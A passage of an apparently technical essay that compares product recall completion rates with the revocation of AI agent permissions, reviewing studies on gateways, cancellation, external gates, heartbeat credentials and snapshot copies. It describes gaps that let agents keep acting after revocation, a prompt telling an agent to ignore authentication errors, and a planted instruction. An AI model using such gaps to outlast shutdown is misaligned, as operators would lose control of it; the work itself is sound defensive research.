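In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars because the controls on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, might not prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that the cars downloaded themselves. Earlier that year, Tesla had recalled 15,869 cars because a seat belt could come loose from its anchor, a fault that a technician had to repair. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) and *Recall Quarterly Report 23V488* (2025).

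| Quarterly report | Autopilot, by download | Seat belt, by technician |
|---|---|---|
| First | 89.7% | 25.0% |
| Second | 94.4% | 53.5% |
| Fourth | 98.1% | 73.7% |
| Eighth | 98.8% | 87.4% |

The first row exaggerates the difference because the seat-belt count ended 18 days after Tesla began notifying owners, while the Autopilot count ended after 50 days. The gap was still 41 percentage points by the second report. NHTSA officials told GAO that over-the-air recalls have very high completion rates because owners have to do very little.

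Other Tesla recalls fit the pattern. In NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025, Tesla's five largest recalls, all software updates, had completion rates between 96.5% and 99.7% by the eighth report. Its seven smaller recalls had rates between 69.4% and 88.7%. NHTSA warns against comparing recalls because parts shortages delay some of them, but one advantage of a software update is that it needs no parts.

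The completion rate for recalls fixed by download also levels off, but at a higher percentage. After a year 37,703 cars lacked the Autopilot update, and after two years 23,728 still did. With 150 of its 10,000 endpoints in an unknown state after 72 hours, the company in the running example is at about the completion rate that Tesla passed after a year.

### What counts as repaired

NHTSA's "remedied" column includes vehicles that a dealer inspected and found not to need the repair, and vehicles that went back into inventory. The agency can't verify the makers' numbers. In a workshop recall, the number depends on dealers recording each job correctly. With a download, the maker can presumably count the cars that report the new software version, which is better evidence than a dealer's record that the update was installed.

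The 98.8% figure measures installations, and a correctly installed update may still not solve the problem. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the investigation that led to the Autopilot recall. NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024, after most of the cars had the update, and opened another into whether the remedy was adequate.

Some cars that Ford dealers had recorded as repaired did not have the right software. Ford staff began checking for this in November 2024. Ford's *Chronology of Defect / Noncompliance Determination* reports that the correct software was on 94.1% of the repaired cars in one recall and 86.1% in another. Ford's *Our Commitment to Quality* (2025) explains that a car far behind on updates may need several downloads in a row, and that a technician could miss one. By March 2025 Ford had issued 18 new recalls to double-check vehicles.

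The audit was then extended to older repairs. In July 2026 Ford recalled 257,868 Focus cars for a fault that can stall the engine, although its records showed all of them as repaired under a 2018 recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V369* (2026), the group includes cars known to have the wrong software and cars whose software version Ford can't confirm because records are missing. Ford treats both as unrepaired. Dealers must now validate the software part numbers before they close the job.

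### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung's recall of the Galaxy Note 7 phone in 2016 combined physical returns with remote disabling. The batteries in both the original phones and the replacements Samsung first sent out could catch fire. In October the US recall grew to about 1.9 million phones.

On 4 November Samsung announced that US customers had returned nearly 85% of the recalled phones, and that an update would keep the rest from charging beyond 60%. By 9 December customers had returned over 93%, and about 130,000 phones had not been returned. Samsung then announced a second update, due from 19 December, that would prevent charging altogether.

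The carrier Verizon refused the same day to distribute the update. It argued that some customers had no other phone and might be unable to reach their families or the emergency services during the holiday travel season. Verizon later agreed to send the update on 5 January 2017. That month Samsung said that 96% of about three million phones worldwide had been returned.

Verizon objected to the timing and to cutting people off, and a 17-day delay partly met its objection. During those 17 days the phones could still catch fire in homes and cars, endangering other people who hadn't chosen the risk. The 60% limit was a reasonable first step because it left the phone usable but annoying to keep. It is hard to say how many returns the limit caused, since news of the fires and a ban on carrying the phone on aircraft were also pushing owners to return it.

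Returned phones are unusually good evidence because Samsung physically had them. The charging updates were for phones that had not been returned, and a phone that never reconnected would not have received them.

### Cleaning computers whose owners never answered

Police have removed malware from computers without waiting for the owners to act. Criminals used a program called Emotet to get into computers and install other malware. In January 2021 police from several countries took over its control servers. Infected computers regularly contacted those servers for updates, so the police supplied a file through them. The file connected the computers to a police server and was set to uninstall Emotet on 25 April.

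German police, working with prosecutors in Frankfurt, prepared the Emotet clean-up as part of a criminal investigation. The US Justice Department stressed that foreign officers, not FBI agents, had placed the clean-up file on the overseas servers. The department counted over 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. The file did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed, so a computer cleared of Emotet could still be under a criminal's control.

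PlugX, a spying program, was harder to clear because one version spread through USB drives. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the IP address of a control server that the program's operators had abandoned. Between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted it every day. Sekoia could have sent PlugX's built-in self-delete command to all of them, but sending commands to other people's computers may be illegal, so it offered the method to national authorities and left the decision to them.

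French police began removing PlugX from infected machines in July 2024. The Paris prosecutor's office, which oversaw the clean-up, estimated that 3,000 machines in France were infected. In the United States, the FBI obtained nine court warrants, the first in August 2024, and tested the deletion command before using it. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. It notified the owners through their internet providers.

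Court papers also mention at least 45,000 US addresses that had contacted the server since September 2023. A computer can use several addresses over a year, and a whole office can share one, so these figures don't show that the FBI cleaned 9% of the infected machines. Nobody knows how many infected computers stayed offline, or how many infected USB drives remain in drawers and could start the infection again.

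### Dividing by the wrong number

A completion rate is the number of units known to be fixed divided by the number thought to exist, and both numbers can be wrong. For vehicle recalls, NHTSA takes the number recalled and subtracts those that makers report as exported, stolen, scrapped or unavailable for other legitimate reasons. It then divides the number recorded as remedied by the result.

A recall's completion rate depends on which vehicles are subtracted from the total. NHTSA (2026) reports that Toyota had remedied 1,389 of the 1,716 vehicles in a small airbag recall by mid-2026, or 80.9%. Excluding the six vehicles that had been scrapped, stolen or exported raises the rate to 81.2%. Excluding another 135 whose recall letters could not be delivered raises it to 88.2%, although most of those 135 may still be on the road with the faulty airbag. In the Takata recalls, up to 30% of the vehicles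 were classed as unreachable for various reasons.

Tesla's reports, by contrast, probably understate the completion rate, because they list none of the two million cars in the Autopilot recall as unreachable or removed. Some of those cars were built for the 2012 model year, and some must have been scrapped in two years. If 10,000 of the 23,728 cars without the update no longer exist, the real rate is 99.3%.

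Let *N* be the number of units recalled, *R* the number recorded as fixed, *a* the share of those records that are correct, and *D* the number of units destroyed before anyone fixed them. The share of surviving units that are really fixed is then

*aR* / (*N* − *D*)

provided that the fixed units all survive. Take a recall of 10,000 units with 8,000 recorded repairs. If 1,000 of the others are scrap and every record is correct, 89% of the surviving units are fixed. If none are scrap and the records are only as good as in the worse of Ford's two audits, the figure is 69%. Both recalls would report 80%.

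The company can get *a* from its sample of endpoints that acknowledged the order. It needs a disposal record or a wiped disk to count a laptop in *D*, because a laptop that has only stopped responding belongs in the same category as Toyota's 135.

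## Experiments on whether an acknowledged revocation stops an agent

Ford's records listed repairs that had not worked, and an AI agent's acknowledgement can mislead an operator in the same way. In the running example, 9,400 endpoints acknowledged the order to disable the plug-in. Several studies from 2026 tested whether such acknowledgements are reliable by revoking an agent's permission or cancelling its work, then checking whether its actions still had effects.

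### Six stages of a revocation

Liu and colleagues studied agents that reach their tools through gateways. Each gateway keeps a copy of the agent's permission, so a revocation has to reach every gateway that might accept it. The issuer sends the revocation to receivers, programs that each pass it on to a group of gateways. The process has six stages:

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
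|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Nobody sends it |
| C1 | The sender has put it in a queue that survives a restart | It never arrives |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged it | The receiver loses it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it | The receiver doesn't pass it on |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored the refusal and returned a receipt | A gateway still lets a call through |
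| C5 | No effect has passed any gateway during a set period | Effects come later, or through a gateway that nobody listed |

For a revoked permission *e* and an observation period *W*, the revocation is complete if

C0(*e*) and, for every gateway *g* that might accept *e*, C4(*g*, *e*) and C5(*g*, *e*, *W*)

This definition omits the middle stages because they only show progress. An endpoint that replies as soon as the company's order arrives has reached C2, and one that saves the order before replying has reached C3.

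Liu and colleagues prove that no analysis of the evidence up to C3 can establish whether a revocation is complete. After C3, every gateway might install the refusal and block all calls, or a receiver might fail to pass the revocation to one gateway, which then lets a call through. The evidence up to C3 is the same in both cases, so any verdict based on it would be wrong in one of them. An observer needs evidence from the gateways and the effects, or a stronger assumption, such as that gateways refuse calls whenever they can't check a permission. Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge leads to the same conclusion about a computer that never replies, while here the conclusion applies to one that has replied.

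These acknowledgements are sent in good faith, but too early. An attacker can also produce false ones. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) points out that a compromised server for managing agents can silently discard a request to revoke one. One proposed defence uses auditing agents, which send the server test requests and check its answers. With this defence, the system kept about 85% of its usual throughput. Requiring several copies of the server to agree on every decision gives stronger protection, but it reduced throughput to about 1% of the usual level.

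### An order that a receiver stored but did not pass on

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues extended their Keycloak test to 16 rented servers, eight of which were gateways. Receivers A and B now served four gateways each. They reused the fixed list of 225 calls, but each call would now create a file or a database row if a gateway allowed it. They assigned 113 calls to receiver A's gateways and 112 to receiver B's. To create the fault, they added a firewall rule that blocked only the messages from receiver B to its gateways. Receiver B could still accept, store and acknowledge the revocation.

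Each of the 30 test blocks had a normal phase, a faulty phase and a recovery phase. In the normal phases, the gateways refused every call. In every faulty phase, receiver B acknowledged the revocation while its four gateways allowed all 112 of their calls. Counts taken directly from the file store and the database confirmed that all 112 took effect. When the researchers removed the firewall rule, receiver B's gateways got the revocation and refused everything. A second set of 16 servers gave identical results.

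About 50% of the calls (112 of 225) got through because the researchers had placed half the gateways behind receiver B and then cut receiver B off. With only one gateway behind it, about an eighth would have got through. The figure therefore isn't an incident rate, and repeating the test 60 times doesn't change that, because nothing in the set-up varied. The experiment does identify the cause, since the researchers changed only the link between receiver B and its gateways, and restoring that link ended the effects. A test bed that researchers build themselves is well suited to finding such a cause, but it can't show how often the link fails in real companies, and its home-made parts may have faults that commercial products lack.

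To check whether their own gateway software had caused the earlier result, the researchers used OPA, an independently maintained program, in place of the part that allows or refuses calls. With one of two copies cut off from updates, 112 of the 225 calls again took effect. A quirk of the original gateways is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the connecting software was still the researchers' own and everything ran on one machine.

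They also built a monitor that reports completion only after every gateway has returned a receipt, the observation period has ended, and every expected call is recorded as refused without effect. They tested it on eight prepared cases, only one of which was complete. A rule that accepted C3 as completion was wrong in seven cases, and a rule that accepted C4 was wrong in five. The monitor made no mistakes, but the researchers wrote both the monitor and the cases. Recording receipts from 1,024 gateways took 3.8 seconds, so 10,000 would take under 40 seconds if the time grows in proportion to the number of gateways.

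The monitor has to know which calls to expect, but nobody can list in advance what a working agent will request. The company could avoid this problem by sending its own test calls. After revoking the plug-in's token, it could use that token to request a harmless test refund through each gateway and check that the billing service records nothing.

### What a live agent did after the revocation

A fixed list of calls can't show how an agent reacts when its permission ends. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, and worked on ten tasks involving files and databases. After the agent's first tool call, the researchers revoked its permission, waited for both receivers to confirm, and then let it continue. They ran each task twice with working gateways and twice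 with the fault.

| | Working gateways | Revocation stored but not passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with further calls | 17 | 18 |
| Further calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

The agent made about two further calls per active run when the gateways refused its calls, and about 19 when the gateways allowed them. An agent soon gives up if its calls are refused, but carries on with its task if they succeed. The fault therefore partly determines the number of attempts, so dividing 344 by 31 wouldn't measure how much riskier the faulty system is. The agent completed only four of the study's 60 runs successfully, and a more capable one might behave quite differently.

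In four of the 20 faulty runs, the agent changed nothing, either because it made no further calls or because its calls had no effect on the data. Anyone watching only for damage would have concluded that the revocation had worked in those runs. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) recommends that tests cover both what an agent did and what unauthorised effects it could still have caused.

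### Ten methods of delivery

Liu and colleagues also simulated ten ways of revoking a permission across 1,000 gateways, with the operator's path to some of them blocked. To pass, a method had to deliver an explicit revocation to every gateway and leave a record that outsiders could check. It also had to limit revoked calls and lost service, and use at most 8.1 messages per gateway. The table gives the results with 20% of the gateways blocked.

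| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Send the revocation, retry, then fall back on a status check | Failed: reached 80% of gateways; no checkable record |
| Send it as a stream of security events | Failed: reached 80% of gateways; no checkable record |
| Poll a signed log every ten seconds (two versions) | Passed |
| Poll a signed list of revoked permissions | Failed: reached 80% of gateways; no checkable record; too much data |
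| Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat | Failed: no explicit revocation or record; 12 messages per gateway |
| Permission expires after 60 seconds | Failed: no explicit revocation or record |
| Check at every call, fail-open | Failed: no explicit revocation or record; 600 messages per gateway |
| Check at every call, fail-closed | Failed for the same reasons; also lost 20% of availability |
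| Send it, with repair by neighbouring gateways and a readable log | Passed |

With a fifth of the gateways blocked, failing closed (stopping by default) reduced availability by a fifth, presumably because gateways that couldn't check permissions also refused legitimate calls.

Of the methods that passed, repair stopped the agent much sooner. It let through an average of 0.9 revoked calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for polling the log, because a gateway that polls every ten seconds may take that long to receive the revocation. But repair needed 8.0 messages per gateway, only just under the limit, while polling needed 6.0. When the simulation blocked half the gateways, repair let through 1.7 revoked calls and failed because it used 9.5 messages, which was over the limit. Polling still passed and let through the same 50.5 revoked calls.

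To their credit, the researchers fixed the limit in advance and reported the failure. But an operator would probably accept 3.5 extra messages to prevent about 49 unauthorised calls at each gateway. The requirement for an explicit revocation matters even more, because a 60-second permission fails for lack of a confirmation, although it expires without needing one. The comparison therefore favours methods that can prove completion, and it isn't evidence against using leases to stop a silent endpoint. The entries are also simplified models of published designs, and real products may perform differently.

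### Cancelling work in progress

Operators can also use an agent's own stop control. Khan found these controls unreliable in six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The standard was that a run should have no further effects after the framework has reported a stop. The tests used no language model. A small program started a tool, cancelled the run or let a deadline pass, and logged when the tool's effect happened.

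In all six frameworks, at least one kind of tool could still complete its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. In the five Python frameworks, this happened with tools that ran on a separate thread. Cancelling made the framework stop waiting for the tool but didn't interrupt the thread, so the tool kept running. Three of the five also ran tools written to accept an interruption, and those stopped when cancelled. In the JavaScript framework, even tools written that way kept running.

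When Khan tested deadlines, the effect happened after the caller had received a timeout in three of the six frameworks. For two of these, Khan had to set the deadline in the surrounding program because the framework had no timeout for a whole run. A fourth kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported a timeout only after the tool had finished. The other two produced no late effects, and one of them does not allow a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt. Late effects are therefore avoidable, and an operator can test a given tool for them in an afternoon.

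These tests show whether each framework allows late effects, but not how often they occur in use. Khan also ran live models 1,200 times, but to test pauses for human approval rather than cancellation. In 215 of those runs, the pause held up one action while another, requested in the same step, went ahead. The tasks were chosen to provoke the problem, and the count ranged from none of 300 runs with one model to 133 of 300 with another. The only evidence on cancellation from outside the laboratory is two public bug reports about cancelled work that kept running, and nobody knows how many other users saw the same thing and didn't report it.

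### A gate outside the agent

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that has to approve each effect. A tool sends the gate a request immediately before it acts and goes ahead only if the gate releases the request. After an operator cancels a run, the gate rejects every request from that run, including those from a thread that is still running. It also records what it has released, so that a restarted task can't pay the same refund twice.

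With the gate in place, no late effects occurred in the repeated framework tests, and none of the 1,200 live runs produced an effect during the pause. The gate also allowed legitimate work. In 20 simulated customer-service conversations, it released all 20 changes that the agent requested and added about a millisecond to each.

All this holds only if every effect passes through the gate. The easiest way to do this is to wrap each tool in 22 lines of Python that check with the gate before the tool acts. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, it acts without checking and nobody notices. Khan therefore also configured the operating system to block all network connections from the tools except the one to the gate, so an unwrapped tool fails with an error the first time it tries to reach an outside service. The network block does not cover local files, so the company would also have to limit where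 the file-deleting plug-in can write on each laptop.

A gate can't call back a payment it has already released. It also has to be reachable, because a tool that gets no answer must not act. If the company ran one central gate for refunds, a silent endpoint without a connection could not issue any, even if the order never reached that endpoint. But if the gate failed, all 10,000 endpoints would stop issuing refunds. A gate on each laptop would let work continue offline, but it would keep approving the plug-in's requests until it received the cancellation. The gateways behind receiver B had this problem. An external gate stops late effects from a cancelled run only after the gate itself has received the order.

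### Work that outlives the process

An agent may also have handed work to other services before it stopped. In the case from Zhu and Wang told at the beginning, a queued message turned a reservation into a transaction after the agent's process had exited. Their protocol for preventing this has four steps:

1. The issuer records that the old authority has ended, and from then on nobody can extend it or delegate it further. This is the cut.
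2. Every service that can carry out an effect starts refusing requests made under the old authority. This is the fence.
3. Each service accounts for the requests it accepted before its fence was in place.
4. The coordinator checks that every message sent between services under the old authority has been accepted, refused or has expired.

The last step is necessary because separate reports can all be correct and still miss work in transit. One service may report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another may report an empty incoming queue just before that message arrives.

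Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 prepared cases. In the central comparison, a worker program scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the effect. With cancellation alone, the effect went through in both cases. The effect also went through with the cut but no fence, because the work had been scheduled before the cut. With both the cut and the fence, the service refused the effect in both cases. The fence still worked after a restart and against a second program that had loaded its data before the cut.

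The worker did the same thing each time, so the difference must come from the fence. But everything ran locally, and the "effects" were entries in a file. The test doesn't show whether a real payment provider would install such a fence for a customer or report what it had accepted beforehand. If a bank or an airline offered neither, the protocol would be incomplete, and the agent's operator couldn't fix that.

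The protocol then gives one of its three verdicts. It reports "not stopped" if there is evidence of live work at any service, even if other evidence is missing. It reports "stopped" only if every service has installed its fence and accounted for its work. Otherwise, it reports "cannot tell". The verdict covers only future effects under the old authority. Payments that a service accepted before the fence may still go through, and undoing them is a separate task.

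A timeout can't count as success, because a missing reply is not evidence that work has stopped. If it did count, the company would mark its 150 unreachable endpoints as stopped at the 72-hour deadline, and a worse network would make the incident appear to end sooner.

Zhu and Wang accept the expiry of a lease as evidence if the clocks can be trusted. But the expiry covers only requests that still need the permission. If a billing service has already accepted a refund for next Tuesday and won't check the token again, the refund will still go out.

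If a service never comes back, the verdict can stay at "cannot tell" forever, so the operator needs a procedure for unresolved cases. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, includes one. The system reports which agents it couldn't reach, how long the revocation took to spread, which actions finished before it and what exposure remains. If the revocation takes longer than a limit declared in advance, the case goes to a person.

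### Withdrawing one delegation among several

Revoking one permission should not stop work that another permission still allows. Suppose the company's refund agent and booking agent both use the same email agent. If the company withdraws the refund agent's delegation, the email agent should stop sending refund notices but keep confirming bookings. The rule in *VERA* achieves this by disabling only agents that have no other valid chain of delegation.

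The researchers replayed delegations from 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, running each 20 times. In 320 withdrawals, the affected agent had a second valid delegation. In all 320, the *VERA* rule kept the agent running, and the simpler rule of disabling everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped it. Both results follow from the definitions of the rules. The repeated runs were deterministic, so the 320 cases are probably 16 different ones counted 20 times each.

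Agents may often be shared in practice. Of 47 workflow graphs extracted from 28 public applications, 31 contained at least one step with more than one parent. These are program steps, not necessarily delegations of authority, but they suggest that the simpler rule would often stop too much.

A rule can also stop too few agents. When the researchers limited a revocation to the issuing organisation's systems, it missed agents elsewhere in all 880 cases where the withdrawn authority had passed to another organisation.

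Another error arises when an operator withdraws several delegations at once. Suppose the company withdraws both the refund agent's and the booking agent's delegations to the email agent. If its software handles each withdrawal separately, it finds the other delegation still in place both times and leaves the email agent running. In tests on random graphs, this approach missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 combinations. The software can avoid the error by removing all the withdrawn delegations from the graph before working out which agents have lost their authority.

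The *VERA* rule assumes that one valid delegation is enough. If sending an email required approval from both departments, losing either approval should stop the agent from sending it. The rule is also wrong for an email agent that an attacker has taken over, because the company then wants the agent to stop even if it still has valid delegations. The rule only determines which agents should lose authority, and the revocation still has to reach the gateways and take effect there.

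An agent that is still allowed to run after one of its delegations is withdrawn may also have unfinished tasks from that delegation. Zhu and Wang require each unfinished task to switch explicitly to a permission that is still valid and sufficient for it. Booking confirmations in the email agent's queue could go out under the booking agent's delegation. No other permission covers the refund notices, so the mail server should refuse them even though the email agent is still allowed to run.

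## Experiments on agent credentials that lapse unless renewed

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, agents kept working because some gateways never received the revocation. A credential that lapses unless someone renews it avoids this problem. In May 2026, Deochake published a design for such a credential and tested it. The design ties a sub-agent's access to heartbeats from the parent agent that started it.

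### How a heartbeat renews permission

The protocol works as follows, with an interval of 10 seconds and a maximum heartbeat age of 30 seconds:

1. The parent gives each sub-agent a credential that names the parent's public key. Every service that will receive the sub-agent's requests stores a copy of that key.
2. The parent numbers the 10-second intervals. In each one it signs the current number and sends the signed message, the heartbeat, to its sub-agents.
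3. When a sub-agent makes a request, it attaches a recent heartbeat and signs the whole bundle with its own key. The bundle includes a random challenge from the service, so nobody can reuse an old request.
4. The service compares the heartbeat's number with its own clock and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three intervals old. Otherwise it checks both signatures and confirms that the credential belongs to that parent.

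The service does all this with a stored key and a local clock. The operator can shut down the sub-agents just by stopping the parent from signing, even if no stop message reaches them. A sub-agent can't produce a heartbeat itself because it doesn't have the parent's private key.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a design proposal, describes tokens that a service can check offline as extremely hard or even impossible to revoke, whereas an online check slows every transaction. Heartbeats let services keep checking tokens offline, but a revocation takes effect only after a delay.

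### From 30 seconds to 40

That delay is the exposure window. Deochake proves that it is at most

*A* + *h* + *ε*

where *A* is the maximum heartbeat age, *h* is the interval and *ε* is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. The interval appears in the sum because the service counts whole intervals. Suppose the parent signs heartbeat 100 at the start of interval 100 and stops immediately. The service accepts that heartbeat until the end of interval 103, which is 40 seconds later. If the parent stops at the end of interval 100 instead, the sub-agents have 30 seconds left. If the service's clock may be one second slow, the limit is 41 seconds.

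A one-hour token can last 3,600 seconds after the decision to revoke it, which is 90 times as long as the 40-second limit with heartbeats. Compared with a five-minute credential, which Deochake also lists, the improvement is 7.5 times, and a 40-second token would do equally well. But heartbeats let the parent sign one message per interval for all its sub-agents, much like Gray and Cheriton's single message extending many leases. A heartbeat is about 168 bytes, so sending one to each of 10,000 endpoints every 10 seconds would take 168 kB a second.

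### What the tests measured

The measured window was 39.2 seconds with 10-second intervals, against a limit of 40, and 7.8 seconds with two-second intervals, against a limit of 8. Deochake also gave a sub-agent one heartbeat and then cut all its communication with the parent. The service accepted the heartbeat until it was four intervals old and then refused it, as the proof predicts. In one stress test, an agent two levels below the root lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit. Deochake counts this as a pass, and the overshoot may be only the time between two attempts.

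*Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents on servers and small devices, uses five-second leases for the directory entries that agents use to find a service. Entries renewed every two seconds were present in all 240 observations, while entries that were not renewed disappeared 5.0 to 5.3 seconds after registration. The test examined only the directory and never called the service.

Deochake then tested heartbeats on five working agents, which ran OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model and made continuous tool calls. During the test, Deochake killed the agent in charge. With one-hour tokens, the workers made another 175 calls during the 44.7 seconds of observation. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

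The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how long their access lasted. The rate also shows what other settings would have allowed:

| Credential | Longest window | Most calls at four a second |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 3,600 seconds | 14,400 |
| Five-minute credential | 300 seconds | 1,200 |
| Heartbeats, recommended setting | 40 seconds | 160 |
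| Heartbeats, as in this test | 20 seconds | 80 |

A one-hour token therefore permits far more than the reported 175 calls. But the 48 calls came from a test with a 20-second limit, and the setting Deochake recommends could have allowed over three times as many.

In another test, a worker's prompt told it to ignore authentication errors and keep calling tools. When the only defence was a guardrail, software that filters an agent's prompts and outputs, the worker made 20 calls after the revocation. With credentials that needed heartbeats to stay valid, the worker kept trying, but the service refused all ten attempts. An expired ordinary token would have had the same effect, because the service refuses the calls whatever the agent's prompt says.

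The largest test with a hierarchy had 49 agents in four levels: one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, the other 48 agents lost access within 16.0 seconds, under the 20-second limit. The lowest level stopped no later than the others, presumably because the service checks a signature for every level up to the root. If it checked only the immediate parent, a coordinator could keep its own workers running.

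Heartbeats added 0.71% to the total running time across five software tasks, so they slowed the work very little. But nobody has published results from a production fleet that uses the protocol. Deochake alone wrote the protocol, proofs, software and tests, and ran the tests on one workstation with simulated network faults. A service on that machine correctly refused 10,000 expired credentials, but Deochake lists delivery to more than 10,000 endpoints, and across distant data centres, as untested.

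A permission can also lapse after each step of a task. In *CreepScope* (2026), an agent running the model Qwen2 received a planted instruction to send a second message after the one its task required, and it tried to do so in every run. Three policies that left the permission in place let the second message out in all nine runs, while a policy that ended the permission after each step blocked it in all three of its runs. Repeated runs were identical, so they amount to one case, but it shows that expiry after each step can block a message that a 40-second window would let through.

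### How often healthy agents lose access

A service can't tell a revoked parent from a lost heartbeat, so it refuses the sub-agent in both cases. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents over 100 intervals and dropped heartbeats at random. At 10% message loss, the service refused 0.15% of legitimate requests. The company's 10,000 agents make 20,000 calls a minute, so that rate would mean 30 wrongly refused calls a minute. Shortening the maximum age from 30 seconds to 10 raised the wrongful refusal rate to 1.11%.

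Deochake explains the low figure by noting that a sub-agent must miss four heartbeats in a row. But the chance of that is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, which is a fifteenth of the simulated rate. The simulation also produced refusals at 1% and 5% loss, where no sub-agent missed more than three heartbeats in a row, so something else must have caused those refusals.

The likeliest cause is the start of each run. A new sub-agent with no heartbeat yet has nothing to fall back on, so losing the first one is enough for a refusal. If *p* is the share of heartbeats lost, the chance of refusal is *p* in the first interval, *p*² in the second, *p*³ in the third and *p*⁴ from then on. The average over 100 intervals is

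(*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + 97*p*⁴) / 100

| Heartbeats lost | Refused in the simulation | Four misses only | With start-up included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.000001% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.07% | 0.0006% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| 20% | 0.39% | 0.16% | 0.40% |
| 30% | 1.24% | 0.81% | 1.20% |

The formula comes close to the simulated results at every level of loss. For a maximum age of 10 seconds, the same reasoning gives a refusal rate of 1.09%, compared with 1.11% in the simulation. If this explanation is right, over nine tenths of the refusals at 10% loss occur in a sub-agent's first 30 seconds. Agents that run for days would have a refusal rate well below 0.15%, but sub-agents that run for only half a minute would have about 3.7% of their requests refused. Giving each new sub-agent a heartbeat along with its credential should prevent most of these refusals.

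Deochake tested two other remedies, and each cut the rate at 10% loss to 0.01%. One sends every heartbeat over two separate paths, which doesn't lengthen the exposure window. It helps only if the paths fail separately, and a laptop with one Wi-Fi connection has only one path.

The other remedy is to issue three heartbeats in advance. A sub-agent holding three future heartbeats can keep working for up to 70 seconds after the parent stops. Deochake argues that this doesn't reduce safety, since the parent can change its key. But every service would then have to receive the new key, and the protocol was meant to make such messages unnecessary.

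All these rates assume that messages get lost independently, but real connections tend to fail for minutes at a time. In a simulation where agents passed heartbeats to three random neighbours, about 11% of agents were unreachable and the service refused 10.8% of requests, whatever the rate of message loss. With five neighbours, every agent was reachable and the service refused no requests. Deochake acknowledges that 40 seconds without delivery would freeze a legitimate group of agents, which is unacceptable for critical work.

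Access returns with the next heartbeat, so many false refusals would last only 10 seconds. Even a refusal that short can end a task if the agent gives up as quickly as the one Liu and colleagues tested. The software around the agent should therefore wait and retry before passing the error to the model.

### Where the time limit fails

The 40-second limit holds only if the parent alone can sign heartbeats. A thief who copies the parent's private key can keep the sub-agents working after the operator has shut the parent down. Deochake therefore requires parents to keep the key in protected hardware. If the key leaks anyway, the operator has to replace the stored public key at every service, and a service that doesn't respond will keep accepting the thief's heartbeats.

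As with leases, a slow clock extends the window. In the tests, a clock 30 seconds behind allowed 70 seconds of access. Ordinary computer clocks can drift by about 1.7 seconds a day without correction, so a machine could fall 30 seconds behind after about 18 days offline. A fast clock shortens the window and, once it is far enough ahead, makes the service refuse healthy agents. For machines without a reliable clock, Deochake proposes a counter. The service accepts only numbers slightly higher than the last one it received, but an unused heartbeat then stays valid until the service receives a newer one.

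Stopping a single sub-agent is harder than stopping all of them. Deochake suggests leaving it out when the parent distributes heartbeats. But the parent signs the same heartbeat for all its sub-agents, and the service's check doesn't tie a heartbeat to one recipient. An excluded agent could therefore pass with a sibling's copy, which it would probably get if agents forward heartbeats to one another. The company could avoid this by giving each plug-in its own heartbeat key. It could then disable the refund plug-in by stopping that plug-in's heartbeat, and the billing service would refuse all 10,000 endpoints, including the 600 silent ones, within about 40 seconds.

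A parent crashing has the same effect as the operator shutting it down. In the 49-agent test, a software fault in the root would have stopped 48 healthy agents. A backup parent with the same key could take over, but the operator would then have to stop both parents in an emergency, and a thief could steal the key from either one.

Some designers want orphaned agents to stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting how long agents can run, so that they shut down if they lose their parent. It also recommends capping the number of agents in case some keep running. The *VERA* rule would let a sub-agent keep running if it has another valid parent, but Deochake's credential names only one parent, so a shared sub-agent would need a credential from each parent.

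Heartbeats also stop an agent only when a service checks them. Like other forms of revocation, they can miss derived credentials and operations already accepted, as Zhu and Wang note. A connection opened before the lapse may stay open. In *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity*, a draft internet standard, Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary (2026) note that losing a key blocks its next use but doesn't close an existing connection. Deochake's agents attach a heartbeat to every tool call, which is safer than checking only at login.

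The plug-in that deletes local files needs no outside service, so an expired lease or a missing heartbeat stops it only if intact software on the laptop checks for it.

### Copies that multiply a permission

A heartbeat shows that the parent was recently running, but not how many copies of a sub-agent are using it. Copying a running agent is now routine. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated cloud environments, saves an agent's files and memory as a snapshot. E2B keeps the snapshot until someone deletes it, and developers can start several environments from it. If the memory contains the agent's private key, every copy can sign requests as the original and attach the same heartbeats.

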